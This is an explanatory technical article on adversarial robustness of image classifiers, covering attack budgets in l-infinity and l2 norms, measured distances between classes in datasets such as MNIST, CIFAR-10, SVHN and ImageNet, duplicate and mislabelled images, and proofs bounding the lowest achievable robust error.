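# Class separation in image datasets, attack budgets, and where adversarial training places decision boundaries

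## Attack budgets, decision boundaries and the distance between classes

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can often make a network err by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on these altered pictures, called adversarial examples. It is partly effective, but it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Whether this loss is necessary depends partly on how far apart pictures of different classes lie, compared with how far an attacker may move them.

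Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet is a far larger database of photographs, and some researchers use a nine-class subset called Restricted ImageNet.

### Images as points

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels per pixel, which makes 3,072 brightness values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. The image is then a point in [0,1]^d, the d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST.

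Two ways of measuring distance (two "norms") matter here. For images x and x′:

- l∞ distance = the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all channels i
- l2 distance = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ), the ordinary straight-line distance

Changing one channel of one pixel by 0.5 moves an image by 0.5 in both the l∞ and l2 norms. Brightening every channel of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it by 0.01 in l∞ but by 0.55 in l2, because the small changes add up in l2.

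The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. The points within ε of an image form a "ball" around it, although in l∞ this ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. If the classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, then z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier does not assign z to c, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and z lies in [0,1]^d, so that it is still a valid image.

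A network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction changes from one class to another, and an image's boundary distance is its distance to the nearest such point. If a correctly classified image has a boundary distance smaller than ε, an attacker with budget ε can make the network misclassify it.

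### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for this field, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust network in the same table has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

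Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that fails may have been too weak. Proofs of robustness give lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

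Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, two of them refined versions of PGD, and counts the network as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran it on 49 defended networks without random components. For all but one network, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. Robust accuracies reported before 2020 may therefore be too high.

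The usual formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the network is badly wrong. E is the average over images. S is the set of perturbations allowed in training, normally a ball whose size is the training radius. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to resist it. In practice, PGD alters each batch of images, and the network then takes a learning step on the altered batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 inside an l∞ radius of 8/255. The formula has no term for points outside the balls, so it doesn't directly constrain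 where the boundary runs in the rest of the cube.

### Why the distance must exceed twice the budget

Suppose x is a picture of a cat and x′ a picture of a dog. A classifier that resists every attack must answer "cat" on the whole ball around x and "dog" on the whole ball around x′. It can do both only if no point lies in both balls. If some z did lie in both, then

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, x′) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

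Two balls of radius ε cannot meet if their centres are more than 2ε apart. If the centres are 2ε apart or less, the midpoint (x + x′)/2 lies within ε of both. The midpoint is also a valid image, because the average of two pixel values between 0 and 1 is itself between 0 and 1. If the two original images belong to different classes, any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them.

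The distance between classes should be compared with 2ε, not ε. If a cat and a dog are 12/255 apart, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot turn one picture into the other, but can move either one to the midpoint, which is 6/255 away. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it cannot be right in both cases.

The separation of a dataset is the smallest distance between any two of its images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated when images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Data pass the test if they are r-separated for some r larger than ε. In l∞, no two images are more than 1 apart, so no dataset can pass at a budget of 0.5 or more. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this limit by noting that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into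 a uniform grey.

### The usual budgets

The table gives the customary budgets, each with the doubled figure that a measured separation has to exceed.

| Dataset | l∞ budget | Twice that | l2 budget | Twice that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, sometimes 0.1 | 0.6 or 0.2 | no standard value | – |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | no standard value | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.063 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
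| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 0.031 | 3 | 6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | no standard value | – |

The CIFAR-10 figures and the l∞ figure for ImageNet are firmly established. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench at exactly these budgets. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also used 8/255 in l∞ on CIFAR-10, and 128/255 in l2, which rounds to 0.5. The other figures are less firmly established. RobustBench has no l2 track for ImageNet, so the value of 3 is based on older practice, including the AutoAttack tests. RobustBench also has no track for MNIST or SVHN, and the SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures are those of Yang and colleagues.

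The choice of budget needs the most care for MNIST, because papers use different values. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, as did Croce and Hein, while Yang and colleagues used 0.1. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses five l∞ budgets for MNIST, from 2/255 to 32/255, the largest of which is less than half of 0.3. For the same distance between classes, the ratio of distance to budget is three times as large with a budget of 0.1 as with 0.3.

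Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took these values from earlier literature, and none of the numbers comes from measuring the distance between classes. The earlier work aimed for changes small enough to leave the true label of every normal image unchanged. Whether a change is that small is a judgement about what people see, and it needs to be checked separately.

### One budget in two norms

A budget in one norm does not translate into a single budget in the other. For any change δ to an image with d channels,

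l∞ size of δ ≤ l2 size of δ ≤ √d × l∞ size of δ.

The right-hand limit applies when every channel changes by the full amount. On CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 55.4 × 0.0314, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can change a single channel by 0.5, sixteen times what the l∞ budget permits, so neither ball contains the other. Spread evenly across all channels, the same l2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per channel.

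In practice, the l2 budget of 0.5 seems easier to defend against than the l∞ budget. Bunzel matched robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture where possible. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on the l∞ track and 4.0 points on the l2 track, but the l2 comparison covers only nine networks.

A separation measured in l∞ does not establish whether a dataset is safe against l2 attacks. For example, two images that differ only by 0.2 in one channel of one pixel are 0.2 apart in both norms. On CIFAR-10, that distance is well above the l∞ requirement of 0.063 but far below the l2 requirement of 1.0.

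### From separated samples to a trained network

Researchers began asking about class separation because adversarial training made networks less accurate on clean, unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In 2018 and 2019, several groups, including Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, argued from theoretical models that some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

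Yang and colleagues responded by measuring the distance between classes in four image datasets. After setting aside a handful of faulty examples, they found the classes were further apart than twice the attack budget, and they concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic. Getting from this measurement to a network that is both accurate and robust takes four steps, each of which can fail independently.

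1. The samples are separated: any two images in the dataset with different labels lie more than 2ε apart, in the attacker's norm. One picture that appears twice under two labels is enough to bring the separation down to zero. There is also some freedom in what to measure. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, found no standard way of measuring separation on a concrete dataset.

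2. So a robust classifier exists for those samples. Since the balls do not meet, one can give every point in a ball the label of its centre. This guarantees a function, but not a network of any particular size. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a straight line that separates a set of points but cuts through the squares around them; a boundary that avoids the squares has to be much more crooked. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image.

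3. So a robust classifier exists for new images. A dataset is a sample, and the distances inside it put no firm limit on how close an unseen cat may come to an unseen dog. Yang and colleagues accept this: they write that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They expect close pairs to be rare, because none turned up between their test and training images.

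4. So adversarial training will find that classifier. A proof that a good classifier exists is not a method of finding it. Training works from a limited number of images and an imperfect attack, and many different boundaries fit the same training balls, including some that do badly on new images. Yang and colleagues leave open how existing methods could train such a network.

If all four steps held for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best networks should have a robust accuracy close to 100%. The best network in the RobustBench tables has about 74%, so at least one step fails, but the measured distances alone are not enough to tell which.

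## Measuring the distance between classes in a dataset

A dataset is a finite list of images, so anyone can compute whether its classes lie more than 2ε apart. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the pixel scale, the resolution and the norm.
2. For each image, find the closest image with a different label, first within the training set and then from the test set to the training set.
3. Look at the closest pairs and decide which of them are copies or labelling mistakes.
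4. Report the smallest distance, with and without the faulty images, and how the distances are distributed.

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the trouble comes from the choice of resolution and from faulty images.

### Scale, resolution and norm

Distances and budgets have to be in the same units. The usual budgets assume channel values between 0 and 1, but most training code also standardises images by subtracting each channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If each standard deviation is 0.25, every distance becomes four times as large, and comparing it with a budget of 8/255 overstates the margin fourfold.

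Theoretical papers sometimes rescale images in another way. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, assume that every image has an l2 length of 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, so their rescaling shrinks distances between images of that brightness by a factor of about 28. For 500 random CIFAR-10 training images, they measured the l2 distance to the nearest other training image, whatever its label. That distance can't be larger than the distance to the nearest image of another class, so it is a cautious substitute for class separation. But a random sample of 500 images includes a member of the closest pair only about 2% of the time.

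ImageNet photographs vary in size, so they need to be resized before the distance between them can be measured. Yang and colleagues shrank the photographs in Restricted ImageNet to 72 × 72 pixels and kept the central 64 × 64. Both steps tend to reduce the l∞ distance between images. Cropping discards pixels, which may include the one with the largest difference. Shrinking replaces neighbouring pixels with something like their average, and the average of several differences is never greater than the largest one. If two images differ by 0.5 in only one pixel, averaging over 2 × 2 blocks reduces the difference to 0.125. The l∞ distances at 64 × 64 are therefore probably lower than at 224 × 224, the size that most ImageNet networks take.

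Resolution has a much stronger effect on l2. Replacing each pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels leaves the l∞ distance unchanged but multiplies the l2 distance by k. Going from 64 to 224 pixels a side makes k 3.5, so the ImageNet l2 budget of 3 corresponds to about 0.86 at 64 × 64, and an l2 separation measured on small images isn't comparable to an l2 budget for large ones.

### Searching for the closest pairs

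For an image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the quantity to compute is

dᵢ = min over all j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ of distance(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the separation is the smallest dᵢ in the dataset. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs with 3,072 channels each. That is a modest job for a graphics card.

The nearest-neighbour search has to be exact. Fast approximate methods sometimes return the second-nearest neighbour, which is harmless in most applications. Here, though, a miss can only raise the reported minimum, making the classes look further apart than they are. In l∞, an exact search can save time by abandoning a comparison as soon as one channel differs by more than the smallest distance found so far for that image.

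Yang and colleagues used exact search to compare training images with each other and with test images, but they did not compare test images with each other. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) included that comparison for CIFAR-10 in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* by pooling the training and test sets. Their minimum l∞ distance between images with different labels is 0.211765, or 54/255, which matches Yang and colleagues' rounded training-set figure. So no two CIFAR-10 test images with different labels are closer than 54/255.

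### Separations in l∞

These are the distances that Yang and colleagues found, after the exclusions described below. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Dataset | Training images | Budget | Minimum, training to training | Minimum, test to training | Training minimum ÷ budget | Half the training minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 | 0.369 |
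| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (64 × 64) | 257,748 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 | 0.090 |

The budget must be below the figure in the last column, or equivalently, the ratio must be above 2. All four datasets meet this condition, but SVHN does so by a much smaller margin than the others. Its closest pair is 24/255 apart and the requirement is 16/255, so a budget of 12/255 would make two balls touch.

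In their caption, Yang and colleagues put the separation at "3× to 7×" the typical budget. That fits MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not Restricted ImageNet, where the ratio is 36. The ratio is so high because the budget is unusually small; the classes in Restricted ImageNet are closer together than those in CIFAR-10. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, the ratio drops to about 11.5, so the separation is still much larger than the budget.

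The choice of budget matters more for MNIST. The training minimum of 0.737 is 3.7 times the required separation at a budget of 0.1, but only 1.2 times the 0.6 required at a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, the comparison already uses the largest of the usual budgets, which *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) lists as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

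In every row the test-to-training minimum is larger than the training minimum. A search over fewer pairs will usually find a larger minimum, and on CIFAR-10 the test-to-training search covers 500 million pairs, compared with 1.25 billion for the training search. The difference therefore does not show that test images lie unusually far from the other classes.

The typical image is much further from the other classes than the minimum distance. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.990 on MNIST, 0.479 on CIFAR-10, 0.264 on SVHN and 0.492 on Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average is about 15 times the attack budget. The minimum depends on a single pair out of more than a billion, so if a dataset fails the test, it is more useful to count the images that have a neighbour of another class within 2ε. A dataset fails whether one pair is too close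 or ten thousand are, but the effect on accuracy would be very different.

Other measures avoid this dependence on one pair. Xiong and colleagues describe the optimal transport distance, which is based on the least movement needed to turn the images of one class into those of another. Because it depends on whole classes, one bad pair hardly changes it, so a large value doesn't rule out a bad pair.

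Later papers have reused the 2020 figures without measuring again, so the exclusions behind those figures matter beyond the original paper. For instance, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) takes its table of separations directly from Yang and colleagues and uses it to prove a result about what a particular kind of network can represent.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

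SVHN and Restricted ImageNet pass the separation test only because Yang and colleagues removed some training images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, and in another very close pair, one picture is plainly mislabeled. They removed three of the 73,257 images. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog. They removed these and two very noisy images.

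With the duplicates kept, the minimum separation is zero in both datasets. But no classifier can label both copies correctly, even without an attack, so it is fair to remove exact duplicates as data errors that have no bearing on robustness.

Mislabelled images are harder to deal with. A picture of a 1 that carries the label 5 lies among the other 1s, so its distance to the nearest image labelled 1 is a distance within one class. Removing it seems right, but the decision depends on a person's reading of a blurry photograph, and the next-closest pair then sets the minimum. Someone who kept deleting the closest pair could reach any separation they liked. The safeguards are to remove an image only because its label is wrong, never because it is close to another image, and to show the removed images, as Yang and colleagues did. Only three images were removed from SVHN, which gives little reason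 for suspicion.

Full ImageNet is much worse, because it contains identical images with different labels, which makes its raw separation zero both within and between the training and validation sets. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared candidate duplicates pixel by pixel in the standard version with 1,000 classes. Among the 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set, they found 29 identical pairs, all with conflicting labels. In the training set, 5,836 images belong to groups of two to four identical pictures, and most of these groups mix classes. Another 797 validation images (1.6%) have an identical copy in the training set under a different label. Duplicates also affect ordinary accuracy. When Kisel and colleagues removed all exact duplicates from the validation set, one network's accuracy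 rose from 85.56% to 86.57%.

Many of these conflicts come from how ImageNet was built, not from mistakes in the usual sense. Its builders collected pictures separately for each class, then asked workers only whether the named object was present. A photograph of a car can pass that check as both "sports car" and "car wheel". Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from more than one class. Some classes also mean nearly the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", so the distance between them is of little use for judging any boundary worth defending against attacks.

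Many labels are also wrong. An expert who checked the validation images of four classes from the weasel family found that 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, but only 2% of the "black-footed ferret" labels were. Inspecting a handful of close pairs would not fix this many errors.

Smaller datasets derived from ImageNet have the same problem. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, found 51 duplicate pairs in the training images of ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and 43 of them had conflicting labels. Five more files appeared in both the training and validation sets, all with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on choosing cheaper classifiers, reports counts of conflicting duplicates in samples from four datasets:

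- CIFAR-10: none
- CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes: 3 in 20,000 images
- Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures: 4 in 40,000
- ImageNet: 8 in 40,000

Counting conflicts in a sample underestimates the number in the full dataset, because a conflict is counted only if both copies of the image are in the sample. A random sample of 40,000 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images contains only 16% of all pairs, so the full training set probably has several times as many conflicts as the sample.

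Nobody appears to have published the minimum distance between classes for a cleaned version of full ImageNet. The claim that "ImageNet" is well separated is based on nine broad classes at 64 × 64 pixels, so it shouldn't be extended to the full 1,000-class benchmark.

Another difficulty is that a search for close pairs often misses near-duplicates, because cropping, mirroring or recolouring a picture can move it a long way in pixel distance while leaving it obviously the same picture. Kisel and colleagues show a validation image labelled "computer mouse" whose altered copy is labelled "mousetrap" in the training set. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives an example from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. For one picture of a bird, an almost identical copy lay at an l2 distance of 7.76, while an entirely different picture was closer,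 at 7.69, so no distance threshold could separate the copy from the non-copy. The researchers instead inspected the 100 nearest candidates for each test image by eye.

### Smaller samples, traffic signs and l2

Yang and colleagues measured only l∞. Risse and colleagues also published distances in l2 and for some other datasets. They define the inter-class distance of an image as the change needed to turn it into an image of another class, which in practice is the distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. Their table also has a column of "largest" distances, taken from the image whose nearest neighbour of another class is furthest away. For CIFAR-10 this value is 0.70 in l∞, which is not the greatest distance between any two images.

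The smallest distances, after removal of duplicates and corrupted images, are these:

| Dataset | Images used | Classes | Smallest l∞ distance | Smallest l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 10 | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 10,000 | 10 | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64) | 98,139 | 200 | 0.27 | 5.24 |
| German Traffic Signs (32 × 32) | 10,000 | 43 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

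The figures of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10 are higher than Yang and colleagues' 0.737 and 0.212. Sample size is enough to explain the difference. A random fifth of a dataset has only a 1 in 25 chance of including both images in any particular pair, and removing images can raise the minimum distance but never lower it, so the smaller number is the one to use where the two tables disagree.

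The smallest l∞ distance between classes in the traffic-sign dataset is 0.07, barely above the 0.063 that a budget of 8/255 requires, and it was measured on only 10,000 images. Using the full training set instead of 10,000 images lowered the minimum by 16% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. A similar drop would put the traffic-sign distance below 0.063. It would still be large enough for a budget of 4/255, the training radius of the traffic-sign network that Risse and colleagues evaluated.

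The traffic sign classes are too close together in l2 for the budget of 0.5 customary for CIFAR-10. That budget requires images from different classes to be more than 1.0 apart, and two of the signs are only 0.90 apart. One such pair barely reduces a classifier's accuracy, and there is no standard l2 budget for traffic signs. But the result shows that wide separation isn't a general property of images and has to be measured for each dataset. Traffic signs are also closer to a real safety application than handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's small images.

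The l2 margin for CIFAR-10 looks large, since the distance of 3.61 is more than three times the requirement of 1.0. The full training set would probably give a smaller distance, but it would still be about 2.8 if l2 fell in the same proportion as l∞ did. Tiny ImageNet also passes, since its l2 distance of 5.24 exceeds the requirement of about 1.7 for 64 × 64 images. That requirement is rescaled from 6, twice the ImageNet budget of 3, because the ImageNet budget is for larger images. Without rescaling, Tiny ImageNet would appear to fail.

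On CIFAR-10, the conflict between accuracy and robustness starts at l∞ perturbations of half the distance between classes. That is 0.135 using Risse and colleagues' figure of 0.27 for the distance, and 0.106 using the full training set. Risse and colleagues mistakenly conclude from their table that the trade-off becomes unavoidable at 0.25 or more, because an attacker can then turn an image of one class into an image of another. Both corrected thresholds are still well above 8/255.

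### What a large or small l∞ distance means

The l∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one channel of any one pixel, so the other differences don't affect it. Changing one black pixel to white in a copy of a photograph puts the copy at the maximum l∞ distance of 1 from the original, although a person might not notice the change. If the two images had different labels, a search for close pairs would miss them.

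MNIST digits are nearly white on a nearly black background, so wherever one digit has ink and another has none, the difference is close to 1. Risse and colleagues observe that turning one digit into another almost always requires changing at least one pixel from almost black to almost white. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can cause the same change without turning it into a different digit. Contrast therefore explains much of the large distance between MNIST classes. Yang and colleagues also ran their search with shuffled labels, which helps show how much of the distance depends on class.

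Small distances can also have causes unrelated to class. If every channel value in two photographs is below 0.07, the photographs are at most 0.07 apart in l∞, whatever they show. Two badly underexposed photographs of traffic signs would be this dark, which is another reason to look at the closest pairs before drawing conclusions from the minimum distance.

Networks often train on altered versions of the images in the search. For CIFAR-10, both Yang and colleagues and Siedel and colleagues padded each training image by four pixels, cut out a random 32 × 32 window and mirrored the result at random. The window has 81 possible positions and the result has two orientations, so each image has 162 versions and the training set has about 8 million. A shifted cat may be closer to a mirrored dog than any two stored images from different classes are to each other. The minimum of 54/255 covers only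 the stored images, so it is an upper limit on the class separation in the data used for adversarial training.

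## Working out what the measured distances guarantee

For separated images, assigning each image's label to the whole ball around it makes a robust classifier. However, this leaves the rest of the cube unlabelled and does not limit how abruptly the classifier's scores change between balls. Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result that gives a formula for the classifier at every point and limits how fast its scores change.

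### A classifier built from distances

Suppose the data are r-separated, so that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Let Xᵢ be the set of all images of class i. For any point x, give each class a score:

fᵢ(x) = distance(x, Xᵢ) / r

Here distance(x, Xᵢ) is the distance from x to the closest image of class i, so a low score means the class is near. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. According to the theorem, this classifier is correct at every point within r of any image.

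The proof uses a property called local Lipschitzness, which limits how fast a function changes near a point. A function f is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if, for every class i and every x′ within r of x,

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Suppose an attacker moves an image x of class y a distance s to x′, where s is less than r.

1. Before the move, the score of the correct class is 0, because x is itself an image of class y. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
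2. Moving a point by s changes its distance to any set by at most s, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most s/r, which makes f locally Lipschitz with L = 1/r.
3. After the move, the score of the correct class is at most s/r, and every other score is at least 2 − s/r.
4. The correct class still leads by at least 2 − 2s/r, which is positive because s is less than r.

Yang and colleagues include s = r in their theorem, but the lead can then shrink to zero. A point halfway between two images exactly 2r apart is equally close to both, so the guarantee is only safe for budgets strictly below r.

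The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54/255 apart in l∞, so r is 27/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, the correct class keeps a lead of at least 2 − 16/27, or about 1.4 of the original 2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also holds in l2.

This argument also applies to networks that don't compute distances, as long as the correct class's score leads by at least 2 at the image itself and no score changes faster than 1/r per unit of distance nearby. Yang and colleagues state this as a separate lemma. It turns the existence result into a goal for training, which is to give the correct class a clear lead on each image and keep the scores smooth around it.

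### A worked example on a line

In a toy dataset, each image is a single greyscale pixel, represented by a number between 0 and 1. The cats are at 0.10 and 0.20, and the dogs are at 0.60 and 0.90. The closest cat and dog are 0.40 apart, so r = 0.20.

| Point | Distance to nearest cat | Distance to nearest dog | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (a cat) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | cat |
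| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | cat |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.75 | dog |
| 0.90 (a dog) | 0.70 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | dog |

An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can move the cat at 0.20 as far as 0.35, where "cat" still leads by 0.5. This equals the minimum lead from the proof, 2 − 2 × 0.15/0.20.

The decision boundary is at 0.40. A boundary at 0.22 would also classify all four images correctly, so clean accuracy would be the same, but a change of just over 0.02 would then be enough to get the cat at 0.20 classified as a dog.

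### The difference from nearest neighbour

This construction resembles the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training image. If the four images above were the only possible cat and dog images, the two classifiers would be identical. But the theorem uses distances to every image a class can produce, while nearest neighbour uses only distances to training images. Yang and colleagues note that the two coincide only when data is unlimited or the full extent of each class is known.

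Suppose cats can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.30 and dogs anywhere from 0.70 to 1. The classes are 0.40 apart, and the theorem's classifier puts the boundary at 0.50, at least 0.20 from every possible image. If the training set contains one cat at 0.05 and one dog at 0.70, nearest neighbour puts the boundary at 0.375. It classifies a new cat at 0.30 correctly, but an attacker can change the answer by moving that cat only 0.075.

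On the stored CIFAR-10 training images, then, nearest neighbour is already perfectly robust at 8/255, but new images may lie closer to its boundary.

### Networks trained on the test set

To test whether a practical network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues deliberately trained standard networks with access to the test images. They used robust self-training, which adds the loss on clean images to a multiple of the loss on attacked ones.

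| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | l∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 100% | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 99.90% | 100% | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 99.98% | 99.99% | 0.1 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the attack succeeded on about one of them. On SVHN, with 26,032 test images, it succeeded on about 26.

These results show that a robust boundary need not be too crooked for a real network to fit. An ordinary wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, can fit one around thousands of photographs, and ordinary training can find it. But the networks were trained on the same labeled images used to score them, so their scores don't show how they would perform on new images. The robust accuracies are also upper bounds, because the paper's main attack, PGD with ten steps, is weaker than AutoAttack, and nobody has proved these networks robust. There is no such network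 for Restricted ImageNet, and the MNIST one was tested with a budget of only 0.1.

### Counting unavoidable errors when some images conflict

The theorem requires every pair of images to be far enough apart. Many datasets have a few pairs that are too close, and at large attack budgets all datasets do. One can still calculate the lowest robust error, which is the smallest share of images a classifier can get wrong under attack.

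Take three cats and two dogs, with these distances in units of 1/255:

| | Dog D | Dog E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 10 | 14 |
| Cat B | 22 | 12 |
| Cat C | 60 | 45 |

With a budget of 8/255, two images of different classes conflict if they are at most 16/255 apart, because an attacker can then move both to the same point. The conflict graph has a line between each conflicting pair, here A–D, A–E and B–E.

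A classifier must fail on at least one image of every conflicting pair. The pairs A–D and B–E have no image in common, so they force at least two errors. Two errors are also enough. No two of B, C and D conflict, so a classifier that fails on A and E can get the other three right. The lowest robust error is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%.

The number of unavoidable errors is the size of the largest matching, which is the largest set of lines with no image in common. Here that number is two, even though there are three conflicts and four of the five images are involved in at least one. For two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that this number of errors is both necessary and sufficient.

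Below a budget of 5/255, the toy dataset has no conflicts and the lowest possible error is zero. At 5/255, the conflict between A and D forces one error, and at 6/255, the conflict between B and E forces another. Larger budgets add conflicts but no further errors, since a classifier that always predicts "cat" gets only the two dogs wrong.

### Two classes and optimal transport

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, express the same calculation as a transport problem. Pair each image of one class with an image of the other, at a cost of 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they do not. Let T be the lowest possible average cost. When the two classes are equally common,

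lowest robust error = (1 − T) / 2.

If the toy dataset contains only cats A and C and both dogs, pairing A with D counts as 0 and pairing C with E counts as 1. T is their average, 1/2, so the lowest error is 1/4. The matching gives the same result, because misclassifying A, one of the four images, resolves both of its conflicts. The transport formula also applies to continuous distributions, where there are no individual images to match.

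Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10), using 2,000 training images from each class. They computed the distance between every pair of images from opposite classes, gave each pair more than twice the budget apart a penalty of 1, and solved the matching problem exactly.

In l∞, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget the error jumps to 50%, because every image can be turned uniform grey. Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog also derived bounds from optimal transport, and Yang and colleagues report that the bounds from both groups are zero at typical budgets. This agrees with the measured separations, since a dataset without conflicts has no unavoidable errors.

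Under l2, larger budgets do create conflicts. Bhagoji and colleagues found a gap between the lowest possible error and the error of adversarially trained networks on the same data, and this gap grew with the budget. Training stopped converging above an l2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a large share of the attacked images lies close to the boundary at these larger budgets.

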